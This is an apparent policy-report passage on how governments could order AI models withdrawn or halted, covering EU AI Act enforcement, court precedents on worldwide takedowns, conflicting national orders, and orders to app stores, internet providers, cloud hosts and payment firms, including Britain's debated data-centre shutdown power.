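The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reports that they went to more than 30 providers, mainly companies not already in informal contact with the office. On 11 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models "in extreme cases".

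In October, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, spoke of requests about security, outside evaluation and monitoring how people use models. According to Bot Mutiny, Euronews reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests after the AI Office found their voluntary disclosures about the summer's incidents insufficient. Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers those incidents, as Constantin (2026) also reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. If the model involved was not yet on sale, one possible defence for its developer would be the Act's exclusion for models still in research.

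By 24 November the Commission had asked both companies for more details, including how many incidents had occurred and where they had affected the EU. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also describes an open letter in which three civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders to follow up the questions with the Act's other powers, up to removing models from the market.

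The main reason to take the withdrawal power seriously is the market that a developer would lose. OpenAI withdrew from Italy within days in 2023, when it had far less business in Europe to protect, and the Commission can close all 27 member countries to a developer that obeys. Fines can also be large. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, calculates that 3 per cent of turnover would exceed €9 billion for Google's parent company, Alphabet. He also points to the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, under which the Commission opened proceedings against X within months of gaining its powers. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, says in The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that an American address does not put a developer beyond the regulator's reach. She is right that an American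 developer can be held liable, but collecting a fine from one is harder.

The Commission's own plans suggest that it is unlikely to order a withdrawal. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls technical dialogues with providers the AI Office's "first tool of choice", though the office may use its formal powers where dialogue is not enough. Christoph says that the unit overseeing the riskiest models is small and that qualified outside evaluators are even scarcer. He cites a report by Pour Demain, one of the groups behind the open letter, that recommends at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The platform proceedings he offers as a precedent produced no fines in their first year. The Commission also has to consider retaliation. President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google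 $1 billion in July 2026 under a different law, according to The Next Web.

For now, the power is more useful as a threat in negotiations than as a way to remove a model quickly. A developer with many European subscribers has good reason to hand over documents, allow tests and promise changes before the Commission requests a withdrawal. To get a model withdrawn within days, the Commission would have to rely on the interim power, which the developer could challenge in court.

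## Can one country order a worldwide halt, and must others respect it?

A court can order a developer under its jurisdiction to withdraw a model worldwide, but other countries generally have no duty to help enforce the order. No court is known to have ruled on such an order for an AI model. Legion's lawsuit over the US order to Anthropic might have led to a ruling, but Legion dropped it before a judge decided it. The nearest precedents are orders to remove search results and social-media posts for users everywhere. Courts have disagreed about those orders, but none of them has held in a leading case that a worldwide order is always unlawful.

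### Two orders that courts kept at home

EU law lets people ask a search engine to stop showing links to certain pages about them in searches for their name. In 2015 France's data-protection authority, the CNIL, told Google to remove such links from every version of its search engine. Google removed them only from its European versions, though it also hid them from anyone searching from France, whichever version they used. The CNIL fined Google €100,000, as European Law Blog's *Google v CNIL Case C-507/17* (2019) recounts. Google asked France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, to annul the fine, and the French judges referred the question of territorial scope to the EU's Court of Justice.

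The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Google (Territorial scope of de-referencing)* (2019) holds that a search engine must in principle remove links only from its versions for the member states. According to the case summary in IPPT's *Google v CNIL* (2019), the judges accepted that a link seen outside the Union could have effects inside it. But they noted that many other countries do not recognise a right to have links removed, that each country balances privacy and freedom of information in its own way, and that EU lawmakers had not chosen to extend the right beyond the Union. DataGuidance reports that the CNIL responded that the judgment did not forbid worldwide removal, and that the CNIL could still order it where a person's rights justified it. The Conseil d'État nonetheless annulled the CNIL's fine in March 2020.

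A judge of the Federal Court of Australia reached a similar result in *eSafety Commissioner v X Corp* (2024). On 15 April 2024 an attacker stabbed a bishop during a sermon in New South Wales, and an 11-second video of the attack spread online. Australia's eSafety Commissioner ordered X to take "all reasonable steps" to remove 65 posts containing the video. X agreed to hide them from users with Australian IP addresses. The Commissioner wanted them hidden from everyone, because many Australians use virtual private networks (VPNs), which make them appear to be connecting from another country.

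Justice Kennett first granted a temporary worldwide injunction, then refused to extend it on 13 May. He accepted that the law protected everyone physically in Australia and that only worldwide removal would keep the video from all of them. But he thought it unreasonable to require worldwide removal, because an Australian official would then control what people in every other country could view on X, which comity ordinarily leaves to each country's own government. Without clear words from Parliament, he would not accept that it had meant to give an official that power.

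He also had practical doubts about the injunction. Experts for both sides agreed that no American court would enforce it against X, and people could still find the video on other sites. The ruling was provisional, and the Commissioner dropped the case the following month, so no Australian court has given a final answer.

Both decisions depended heavily on what lawmakers had written. If a parliament expressly gave its regulator the power to halt a model worldwide, a judge like Kennett would have much less room to read that power narrowly. The EU's AI Act does not do this, since it refers only to the Union market.

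### Two orders that could reach everyone

Nine days after the Google judgment, the same European court took a different view in a case about a Facebook post. A user had shared an article about Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek, who chaired the Austrian Green party, and added insults. Austrian courts found that the comment damaged her reputation and suggested, without evidence, that she had been involved in unlawful conduct, according to SVW's *Countries can order Facebook to take down content and restrict worldwide access*. Facebook then disabled access to the post in Austria only, according to Stones Law's *National courts can order worldwide takedown says CJEU in case against Facebook*.

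The press release on the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-18/18 Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook Ireland Limited* (2019) states that EU law does not prevent a national court from ordering removal worldwide, "within the framework of the relevant international law". The two judgments are compatible because the court decided in the first that EU privacy law did not require worldwide removal, and in the second that EU law on online services did not forbid it. The court left the hardest part of the problem, working out what international law allows, to each member state.

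The fullest argument for a worldwide order is in the Supreme Court of Canada's *Google Inc. v. Equustek Solutions Inc* (2017). Equustek, a small technology company in British Columbia, accused a distributor called Datalink of relabelling its products and using its trade secrets to build a competing product. Datalink abandoned its defence, left the province and kept selling to customers worldwide in breach of several court orders. Google removed 345 of Datalink's pages from results on google.ca, but Datalink moved the material to new pages. A judge then ordered Google to remove Datalink's websites from its results everywhere.

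The Supreme Court upheld the order by seven votes to two. Google did business in British Columbia through its advertising and search services, so the province's courts had power over the company. The majority held that a court with such power can control a company's conduct anywhere in the world if its order would otherwise be ineffective. Most of Datalink's sales were outside Canada, so hiding its sites only from Canadians would not have prevented most of the harm to Equustek. Google could also carry out the order from wherever it controlled the search engine, at very little expense.

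Google objected that the order offended comity because other countries might not have granted it, or might even forbid Google to obey it. The majority called this objection "theoretical" because Google had not identified any foreign law that it would break by obeying. If Google found one, it could ask the British Columbia courts to change the order.

The two dissenting judges agreed that the court had the power to make the order but thought it should not have used it. They reasoned that Google had done nothing unlawful, that nobody had shown the order would work, and that the order was called temporary but was effectively final because it left Equustek little reason to go to trial. A developer might make the last argument against a halt, because if the case takes two years, the model may be obsolete before anyone decides whether the government was right.

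Google took the dispute to California, where it won a ruling that American courts would not enforce the Canadian order. Equustek did not oppose the motion. Judge Edward Davila of the US District Court for the Northern District of California based his *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunctive Relief* (2017) on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from liability for material that other people provide. He therefore did not need to consider Google's arguments about free speech and comity. An AI developer could not easily use the same defence, because its own model writes the answers.

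Google then asked the British Columbia court to lift its order. The judge refused in April 2018, because Google would not break any American law by obeying. The American ruling only protected Google from enforcement in the United States, and Google still had a business in Canada to lose, so the Canadian order kept its practical force.

### How other countries can refuse

Courts have long refused to enforce other countries' penal laws. Chief Justice John Marshall wrote for the US Supreme Court in 1825 that "the Courts of no country execute the penal laws of another." A law is penal in this sense if it punishes a wrong against the state, so the rule usually covers a regulator's fine but not damages that a court awards to an injured person. The rule is one reason European regulators have struggled to collect fines from Clearview AI.

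Many courts extend the refusal to other public-law claims, in which a government asserts its own authority or interests. In 1988 Australia's highest court refused to help the British government suppress *Spycatcher*, the memoir of a former British intelligence officer, even though the two countries were close allies. A withdrawal order is plainly an exercise of governmental authority, so a foreign court would probably refuse to enforce one unless a treaty or special statute provides otherwise.

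The rule limits what courts will do for a foreign government, but a company may still decide to obey. The anti-racism group LICRA and a Jewish students' union sued Yahoo in Paris over auctions of Nazi objects on its American site. In 2000 the court ordered Yahoo to stop people in France from reaching the auctions, with a penalty of 100,000 francs for each day of delay. A federal judge in California ruled in 2001 that enforcing the order would violate the First Amendment. An appeals court set that ruling aside in 2006 without settling the free-speech question, partly because some judges thought the dispute premature. By then Yahoo had banned most Nazi items from its auctions worldwide, which went further than the Paris court had asked, though it denied that the French order was the reason.

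Britain is now meeting the same resistance. Its communications regulator, Ofcom, enforces the Online Safety Act against foreign services that have many British users. It decided that 4chan, an American message board, was one of these services because more than 7 per cent of the site's 20 million monthly visitors were in the UK. *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act* (Curcio, 2026) reports that Ofcom had imposed £520,000 in penalties on the site by September 2026. 4chan and the company behind another forum, Kiwi Farms, had asked a federal court in Washington to stop the enforcement. Both said they had no presence or equipment outside the United States.

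Judge Rudolph Contreras dismissed the case on 15 September 2026. He found that Ofcom was enough of a British government body to be immune under the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act, which shields foreign states from most lawsuits in American courts. Reason's *4chan & Kiwi Farms Can't Sue U.K. Internet Regulator in American Court* (2026) quotes his view that the companies were using American courts "as a sword against Ofcom rather than as a shield".

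The judge expected 4chan to be fairly well protected from Ofcom. He wrote that Ofcom would probably have to ask an American court to collect its money, and that American courts generally decline to enforce foreign judgments that violate the Constitution and need not enforce penal ones. *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case* (Byrne, 2026) includes these passages. Preston Byrne, who is 4chan's lawyer, treats them as settling the matter. That is too strong, because the judge did not need them to reach his decision and they bind no other court. But they apply a very old rule, and Ofcom would be taking a considerable risk by testing it.

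Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told a parliamentary committee in October that if foreign courts get in the way, there will come a point when "we won't be able to recover that money", according to a report relayed by Tsai (2026) in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case*. Companies had paid two of the eleven fines Ofcom had issued since March 2025. Of the sites that had not paid, four had blocked British users and three were running as before.

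Those figures cover only the companies that Ofcom fined. By April 2026, it had sent information notices to 197 businesses with American addresses, and almost all of them complied quietly, according to the Office of Rep. Warren Davidson (2026). Davidson, an Ohio Republican, is campaigning against foreign censorship, so he has a reason to make the pressure sound effective. Still, most companies would plausibly rather answer a regulator's questions than find out whether it can punish them. Answering questions is also much cheaper for a company than turning off a product worldwide.

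Davidson's HOMEFRONT Act, which he introduced on 8 September, would stop American courts and agencies from helping to enforce foreign censorship laws that conflict with the First Amendment. It would also rule out extradition and allow Americans to sue the foreign regulator. The similar GRANITE Act was before both houses of Congress in October. Either bill would remove the immunity that caused 4chan to lose its case.

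Congress unanimously passed a narrower law of this kind in 2010, according to R Street's *How the GRANITE Act Fights Foreign Censorship of Americans*. That law, the SPEECH Act, bars American courts from enforcing foreign defamation judgments that fail First Amendment standards. A Wyoming version of the GRANITE Act failed in the state's House in March 2026, according to LegiList's *Wyoming GRANITE Act* (2026). Even if passed, it would have had little effect on a foreign regulator, because a state cannot override the federal law on immunity, as ITIF's *The GRANITE Act Can Reshape the Fight Against Foreign Censorship* (2026) explains.

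An AI developer could use these bills only if it persuaded a judge that the foreign order was censorship. It would have a reasonable chance if the government had objected to the model's answers about politics, but a much harder argument to make if the government had shown that the model was writing code to attack power stations.

### Laws that forbid obedience

A country can go further and forbid companies to obey a foreign order. The EU adopted its blocking statute in 1996 in response to American sanctions that penalised European companies for trading with Cuba, Iran and Libya. It updated the list of foreign laws the statute covers in 2018, after the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran. European companies may not comply with the listed laws unless the European Commission authorises them to, and European courts may not enforce foreign judgments based on those laws. A company that suffers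 loss because someone else complied can sue for damages.

The Bank Melli case shows how conflicting laws can put a company with customers on both sides in an uncomfortable position. In 2018 the German firm Telekom Deutschland cancelled the phone and internet contracts of the Iranian bank's Hamburg branch. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2021 that the blocking statute applied even though no American official had specifically told Telekom to cancel them. But it also told the German court to consider whether reinstating the contracts would cause disproportionate losses for Telekom, whose group earned about half its turnover in the United States.

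The 2018 list in the EU's blocking statute covers American measures on Cuba and Iran, but not the general export controls that the Commerce Department used against Anthropic. The Commission could propose adding those controls, but the statute binds people and companies based in the EU. With that change, it might stop a European subsidiary or cloud company from cutting off a hospital, but the developer's American managers could still do so from San Francisco.

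Some American politicians want a comparable rule. *US mulls visa bans and stripping immunity from EU officials enforcing censorship* (Brussels Signal, February 2026) reported that prominent Republicans were considering barring social-media platforms from complying with EU orders that affect users in the United States. If Congress extended such a ban to AI, an American developer that obeyed a European order for a worldwide halt would break US law, the kind of conflict that Canada's judges called theoretical in Google's case.

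### When the danger comes from abroad

In the Australian case, the government mainly wanted to control what its own residents saw. X could hide the 65 posts from most Australians and keep them visible to everyone else. Such a local block works badly against a dangerous model, because the model can harm people even in a country where nobody uses it.

Suppose a model has 200 million users, 5 million of them in one country, and criminals abroad are using it to break into that country's hospital computers. If the government blocks the model at home, the other 195 million users still have it, including the criminals. The hospitals could be worse off if their security staff had been using the model to find and repair weaknesses. Only an order that reaches users abroad could prevent the attacks.

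The best argument for a worldwide order is that conduct abroad can cause harm at home, and *Equustek* supports it well. Most of Datalink's buyers were outside Canada, and the majority of the court extended the order to cover them because their purchases were harming a Canadian company. The *Lotus* case also supports this argument, because the Permanent Court accepted that a state has authority over effects on its own territory.

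The comparison is limited because the Canadian order inconvenienced only one dishonest seller and its customers, while a worldwide halt would take a useful tool away from 195 million people, nearly all of whom have nothing to do with the attacks. Justice Kennett thought that even a temporary order with such broad effects would need strong evidence of likely harm and good reason to think that it would work. A government might have strong evidence of harm but no good reason to think that a halt would work. If the criminals could do the same work with another model, as Anthropic's tests suggested about the jailbreak of June 2026, a halt would do very little to protect the hospitals.

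A government should also consider narrower measures with worldwide reach. It could order the developer to close the attackers' accounts, or to refuse certain cybersecurity requests from everyone. Other countries would have less reason to object, because their residents could still use the model for almost everything. These measures might fail if the attackers kept opening new accounts or knew how to get round the safeguards, and then the case for a full halt would be much stronger.

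International law has an old precedent for pollution that crosses a border. In the 1920s and 1930s, fumes from a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, damaged land in Washington State. The United States and Canada took the dispute to arbitration. In 1941 the tribunal held that no state may let its territory be used to cause serious injury by fumes in another state, if there is clear and convincing evidence of the injury. It then limited the smelter's emissions but let the smelter stay open.

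The *Trail Smelter* ruling concerned smoke rather than software, but a country that suffers attacks from a model abroad could use it to argue that the developer's home country has a duty to control the danger. The ruling offers less support for ordering the developer to act, because the United States brought its claim against Canada and did not order the smelter's owner to do anything.

### Would every country gain a veto?

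If one country may switch off a model for everyone because of harm at home, every other country can claim the same power. Maciej Szpunar, the advocate general who advised the Court of Justice in the Google case, warned that less democratic regimes might copy worldwide removal to censor the web, according to Chambers' *ECJ confirms territorial limitations of the right to be forgotten*. The free-expression group ARTICLE 19 objected to the Facebook judgment partly because it let a court in one member state order posts removed for users elsewhere. A government that disliked a model's answers about its leaders could easily call the model a threat to public order.

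If each of the 193 members of the United Nations could order a worldwide halt, and each independently had a 1 per cent chance of doing so in a given year, the chance of at least one order that year would be 1 − 0.99¹⁹³, or about 86 per cent. People everywhere could then use only models that no government had chosen to stop.

Most orders for a worldwide halt would fail, because a developer would rather leave a small market than give up all the others. The power to stop a model everywhere would belong mainly to the developer's home country and a few large markets. The United States in effect used this power against Anthropic in June 2026. Even if countries refused to recognise worldwide orders, the home country would still hold the strongest veto.

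The usual answer to the objection is to limit worldwide orders to grave dangers that cross borders. Courts could take most of the conditions needed for such orders from the cases above. The legislature should have granted the power in clear words. The government should have strong evidence of serious injury and show that neither a local block nor a narrower measure would prevent it. The developer should be able to return to court if another country's law forbids it to obey. An order that expired after a few weeks unless a judge renewed it would also address much of the Canadian dissenters' concern that temporary measures become permanent.

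Critics can fairly reply that each government would decide for itself whether a danger was grave. Foreign courts could partly check this if a country passed a law requiring its judges to enforce another state's halt order when it met these conditions and to refuse it otherwise. A government facing a real emergency would then have a reason to show its evidence, and one that wanted to silence a chatbot would get no help from those courts. No country is known to have passed such a law for AI.

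The veto objection also covers only the mistake of stopping a model that people should have been able to use. A home country that tolerates a model capable of crippling power grids has made a safety decision for everyone else too. When a court wrongly leaves a post online, the damage is usually limited and other courts can compensate the victim. A large attack on a country's hospitals could kill people before any court heard the case. A halt, by contrast, can be lifted, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 within three weeks. The veto objection is therefore strong against permanent bans and orders about what a model may say, but much weaker against a short halt based on good evidence of grave danger. Even a short halt, though, can hurt people who depend on the model.

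### Opposite orders about a hospital network

In the earlier example, a developer has its headquarters in country A and a copy of its model in country B. Forty hospitals in B use the model to decide which emergency scans a doctor should read first. Officials in A discover that attackers are using the model against power stations and order the developer to stop serving all users worldwide within 24 hours. B's health ministry orders the developer to keep serving the hospitals for 90 days while they move to another system.

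A court would first ask whether the developer could obey both countries. In *Hartford Fire*, a 1993 case about London insurers, the US Supreme Court found no conflict where a company could comply with the laws of both countries. The developer should therefore ask A for an exemption and ask B whether an older model would be enough. An exemption is realistic, since the Commerce Department let approved organisations return to Mythos 5 while Fable 5 was still unavailable. If B's law allowed the service to continue but did not require it, there would be no conflict, and the developer would have to obey A.

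Suppose that A refuses an exemption and B insists on this model. The *Restatement (Third)*, the American summary of international law from 1987, gives priority to the place where the act happens. In general, a state may not forbid a person to do something in another country that that country's law requires, or require a person to do something there that that law forbids. This rule favours B if the hospitals' copy runs on a server in B, but A if B's hospitals get their answers from a server in A. Many services choose the server automatically, so the legal answer might change with the routing. It might also be unclear where the act happens if the copy runs in B but engineers in A have to keep it working.

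The developer's other protection is the defence of foreign compulsion, which lets a court excuse someone for breaking one country's law because another country's law required it. Under the newer *Restatement (Fourth)*, an American court may excuse the breach or reduce the penalty if the defendant was likely to suffer severe sanctions abroad and had tried in good faith to avoid the conflict. The court may do so only as far as the statute permits. A developer that had quietly asked B's ministry for the order would not have acted in good faith.

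The defence can succeed, but it can take years. American buyers sued Chinese makers of vitamin C in 2005 for fixing prices, and the makers replied that Chinese law had required them to. A jury found against them. In 2018 the US Supreme Court held that judges should give a foreign government's account of its own law respectful consideration but need not treat it as conclusive. An appeals court dismissed the case on comity grounds in 2021. That dispute was about money, and a judge would probably be more reluctant to excuse a developer for disobeying an order meant to protect power stations.

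The table assumes that both countries follow the American approach, which they might not.

| Situation | Do the orders truly conflict? | How courts would probably treat the developer |
|---|---|---|
| A offers exemptions, but the developer has not applied | Not yet | With little sympathy in either country |
| B permits the service but does not require it | No | It must obey A |
| B requires the service, and the hospitals' copy runs in A | Yes | A may forbid the service; B's courts have good reason to excuse the developer for stopping |
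| B requires the service, and the hospitals' copy runs in B | Yes | B has the better claim; a court in A may excuse the developer or reduce its penalty |

With 24 hours to decide, the developer's managers would think mostly about which government could hurt them. They live in A, where they might go to prison, while B can fine the company and perhaps exclude it from one market. They would probably cut off the hospitals even if the copy ran in B and the law favoured B.

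If B instead ordered the worldwide halt and officials in A required the service to continue, the managers would obey A, and B would get a halt only on its own territory. In the original case, where A orders the halt, B would do better if a cloud company in B operated the hospitals' copy. B's officials could order that company to leave the copy running, and the managers in A might have no way to switch it off themselves.

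## Can a government order app stores, cloud hosts and networks to act instead?

A government that cannot make a foreign developer obey can often give orders to companies the developer depends on. Apple and Google distribute the developer's app, local operators carry its traffic, and a cloud host may run a copy of its model. These intermediaries usually have staff and money in the country, and most lose little by dropping one product, so they are more likely to obey than the developer. But each controls only one part of the service. An order to an intermediary typically makes a model harder to use in one country and leaves it running elsewhere.

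The times in the table are rough estimates for a company that cooperates.

| Who receives the order | What stops | What keeps running | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| App stores | New downloads and updates in that country | The website, and apps already on phones | Hours |
| Internet providers | Most connections from that country's networks | The model itself, for everyone else | Hours or days |
| Payment firms | Payments by residents | Free access, and subscriptions until they expire | Days or weeks |
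| Cloud hosts and data centres | Copies of the model in that country | Copies elsewhere, which may take over the traffic | Minutes or hours |
| Chip suppliers | Growth in the developer's computing power | The current model, on chips it already has | Months or years |

### Berlin's notices to Apple and Google

The Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) turned to the app stores after DeepSeek did not comply with a request. On 6 May 2025 it had asked the Chinese developer to remove its apps from the German stores, stop sending users' data to China, or meet the legal conditions for sending it. On 27 June, after coordinating with the regulators of three other German states, it reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content. It sent the notices to the two groups' Irish companies, which operate the stores in Europe.

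The commissioner, Meike Kamp, used Article 16 of the Digital Services Act, which lets anyone report illegal content to an online platform. The platform must review the report and decide what to do, but it need not remove anything. It can lose its protection from liability if it knows about illegal content and leaves it up, but a report establishes that knowledge only if a diligent company could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination.

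DeepSeek's case needed that kind of examination because the legal argument against it was disputed. Kamp argued that the company was transferring personal data to China without the safeguards the GDPR requires. In Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns*, Christakis replies that a foreign company collecting data directly from users does not "transfer" it in the GDPR's sense. IAPP's *DeepSeek and the China data question* points out that the joint guidelines of Europe's own regulators give an example very like DeepSeek as a case where the transfer rules do not apply. DeepSeek may well have broken other parts of the GDPR, but Kamp's notices relied on the transfer rules.

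Google answered, "We don't intend to remove the app." According to Pulse-Z's *Berlin pushes back*, Apple had not replied by August 2025 and the app was still available. In Digital Policy Alert's database of government measures, the entry *Data Protection Commissioner issued a notice to Apple and Google* listed no further step in the case by early December 2026.

Christakis thinks Berlin should have used a binding order of the kind described in Article 9 of the same act, which a company can challenge in court. That would have been harder, because Article 9 sets out what an order to a platform must contain, but the authority needs another law that gives it the power to issue one. heise online's *Berlin data protection authority wants DeepSeek to be blocked in app stores* notes that regulators normally punish GDPR violations with fines and that a block would be new. Kamp could send a notice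 without first establishing that German law allowed her to order a block, so the notice was quick to send but easy for Google to refuse.

### South Korea's suspension and the TikTok law

South Korea got DeepSeek's app removed from local app stores much faster by dealing with the developer. In February 2025, DeepSeek admitted to the country's Personal Information Protection Commission that it had launched there without meeting local privacy rules. The commission recommended suspending the app while DeepSeek made changes. DeepSeek agreed, and new downloads stopped on 15 February. People who already had the app could keep using it, and the website stayed open. Downloads resumed on 28 April, after DeepSeek revised its privacy policy.

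The suspension was useful to the commission because DeepSeek wanted to return to the stores, as OpenAI had wanted to return to Italy in 2023. It did little to reduce existing use and would have been a poor response to a dangerous model. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (2026) examines how regulators in Europe and Asia treated the company and whether their measures slowed its growth worldwide. Its subtitle, "Regulatory Storm, Global Surge", suggests that they did not.

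The American law on TikTok, a video app that the Chinese company ByteDance then owned, relied on penalties. Congress passed it in April 2024 and gave ByteDance 270 days to sell the app's US business. If it missed the deadline, app stores could no longer distribute or update TikTok in the United States, and hosting companies could no longer support it there. A company that broke the rule faced a civil penalty of up to $5,000 for each American user who had access as a result. TikTok had about 170 million American users, so the largest possible penalty was $850 billion, more than the combined 2024 revenue of Apple and Google's parent company.

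The Supreme Court upheld the law on 17 January 2025. TikTok went offline in the United States the next evening, shortly before the deadline, and Apple and Google removed it from their stores. On 19 January President-elect Donald Trump promised that companies would not face penalties for helping to restore the service. TikTok's hosting companies accepted the promise, and the app was working again that day for people who already had it. Apple and Google kept it out of their stores until 13 February, after the attorney general wrote to reassure them.

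The stores had good reason to hesitate, because a president's promise does not repeal a statute and a later administration might have sued them for the penalties. Trump delayed enforcement several times, and in January 2026 ByteDance moved the US business into a joint venture in which it holds less than a fifth.

Google therefore removed one Chinese app within hours and refused to remove another. The main difference was the penalty for refusing, which could have been ruinous under the TikTok law and was close to nothing in Berlin. The TikTok law also covered hosting companies, so it could cut off people who had already installed the app, which a store cannot do. But Congress took months to pass the law and allowed nine more before it took effect, so a government would have to pass something similar in advance to use it in an emergency.

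The existing law would be of little use against a chatbot. It lets the president add other apps controlled by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, but Congress wrote the definition for services on which users see each other's posts. A chatbot that people talk to privately does not fit that definition well, and the law would not cover a model from a French or British company at all.

### Internet providers and payment firms

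A country with no servers and no cooperative app store can still order its internet providers to stop their address-lookup systems from finding a website, or to refuse traffic to the numerical addresses of the site's servers. The developer cannot prevent this, though residents have several ways around it.

Internet providers may find it hard to block one model without blocking much else. Many websites share addresses through content delivery networks, so blocking one address can cut off unrelated services. Italy's anti-piracy system, which requires providers to act within 30 minutes of a report, cut off Google Drive for several hours in October 2024. A company that uses a model through Amazon's Bedrock sends its requests to an Amazon address that also serves other developers' models. Because the traffic is encrypted, the internet provider cannot tell which model a request is for. It could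 block all of them or none, so the government would do better to send its order to Amazon.

Payment firms can cut off a developer's income from a country. Under Britain's Online Safety Act, Ofcom can ask a court to order payment and advertising companies to stop dealing with a service that breaks the act. It can also ask for a separate order requiring internet providers and app stores to restrict access. Stopping payments would have little effect on a free chatbot like DeepSeek's, and large customers of a paid service could get around the order by paying through a subsidiary in another country.

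Payment companies can act quickly even without an order. In late November 2010 the publisher WikiLeaks began releasing secret American diplomatic cables, and within about ten days PayPal, Mastercard and Visa had all stopped handling donations to it. No court had found that WikiLeaks had broken the law. PayPal cited a letter in which the US State Department had called the publication illegal. More than two years later, in 2013, Iceland's Supreme Court ruled that Visa's local partner had to resume processing donations.

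### Stopping the machines

A country has much more direct power over a model when the servers running it are on its soil. Its police can enter the data centre and disconnect the machines, whether or not the developer accepts its laws. Usually an official would only have to phone the cloud host's local company, which can stop the model within minutes and leave the rest of the data centre running. Cutting power to the whole data centre would also shut down the systems that banks, hospitals and shops run there.

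A cloud host may not know which machines to stop. Amazon knows where the copies of a model on Bedrock are, because its own staff install them. But if a developer rents bare machines and runs its own software on them, the host may see only that a customer is using many chips.

Stopping the local copies may make little difference to users, because the developer can send their requests to another region. Suppose a developer runs its model in eight regions of equal size, each at 70 per cent of capacity. If a government shuts one, the load on the other seven rises to 80 per cent (8 × 70 ÷ 7), and customers notice slightly slower answers at most. If the regions had been running at 90 per cent, the load would rise to about 103 per cent, and the developer would have to ration use until it found more machines. A country with one region in eight can therefore only inconvenience a busy developer, but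 a country with most of the machines could come close to stopping the model worldwide, at least for a while.

The government could close part of this gap by also ordering the host's local company not to pass residents' requests to other regions. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science and technology committee, told MPs that Amazon and Microsoft hold an estimated 70 to 80 per cent of Britain's public cloud market (Hansard, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026). Orders to these two companies would reach most British customers who use models through the cloud, but not those who buy directly from the developer.

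Amazon and Microsoft are American, so the United States has more power over them than Britain does. If it had a suitable law, the US government could order either company to stop hosting a European developer's model in every region. In June 2026 Amazon's cloud business revoked access to Anthropic's models everywhere at Anthropic's request. A government order to Amazon could cut off access in the same way, even if the developer objected.

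### Britain's proposed shutdown power

For much of 2026, British politicians debated whether ministers should be able to shut down data centres in an AI emergency. Alex Sobel, a Labour and Co-operative MP, proposed adding this power to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which extends Britain's cybersecurity rules to larger data centres and other businesses. UK Parliament's *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026) lists eleven other sponsors, including Labour, Conservative and Plaid Cymru MPs.

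Under Sobel's clause, regulations could let a minister order the shutdown of a data centre or an AI system running in one. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that the system had caused or contributed to a compromise of important networks, and that the compromise posed a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption of essential services or severe harm to human life. So the minister could not shut down a model just because tests had shown it was capable of such an attack. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days.

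The clause would also have required operators to install the equipment needed for a shutdown, keep a secure line open to the minister and hold regular exercises. These preparations may be the most valuable part of the proposal, because an operator that has never rehearsed stopping one customer's model may have to choose between acting slowly and switching everything off.

MPs debated the clause on 16 June, four days after the US order to Anthropic. Onwurah cited that order in the debate as a reason to worry about Britain's dependence on foreign technology. The bill left the Commons that day without the clause. In the House of Lords, Lord Clement-Jones and Baroness Kidron proposed a revised version, printed in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026). It would place duties on data-centre operators and on companies that provide AI systems to a substantial number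 of people in the UK. Breaking the regulations would be punishable by up to two years in prison. An American developer with many British users would fall within that wording even if it had no machines in Britain. But the proposed powers to close premises and turn off systems would be hard to use against a developer whose premises and systems are abroad.

Andy Burnham's government rejected the idea of an AI "kill switch" on 11 September. The Cabinet Office said the UK "cannot simply turn AI off", Lloyd (2026) reported in *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch' to stop attack*. The government argued that blocking a dangerous model inside Britain would do little if the model remained available elsewhere, according to a BBC report relayed in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now warns about the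 dangers of advanced AI, also considered a single country's switch unworkable without cooperation from AI providers and across the whole infrastructure, according to Monitor's *Britanski parlament zavrnil stikalo za izklop umetne inteligence* (2026).

This objection is strong if the model runs in Virginia, but weaker if the attack is coming from machines in Slough, because shutting them down would end that part of the attack and force the attacker to find computing power elsewhere. Hospitals might gain a few hours to disconnect their systems. The government's argument shows that the power would often be insufficient, but it can still be worth having if keeping it in reserve has few drawbacks.

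The bill may already give ministers some of this power. Part 4 lets them direct regulated companies in the interests of national security, and those companies would include operators of the larger data centres. A minister might try to use such a direction to stop a model, though Sobel and his supporters evidently wanted a more specific power and an operator that had practised carrying it out.

The government later sought different powers over AI companies through an amendment tabled on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment as a way to understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent a recurrence, with detailed regulations to follow. Smith (2026) writes in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that it would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world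 and test their products. Ministers could use the findings to warn hospitals or press a developer for changes, but the inspections themselves would not shut a model down.

On 7 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, said that an AI law was "not something any one country could pass" and warned that such a law could cut Britain off from the newest models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). Developers can withhold their products, so a government that depends on foreign models has to consider how those developers will react before it claims the power to shut the models down.

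### Limiting the supply of chips

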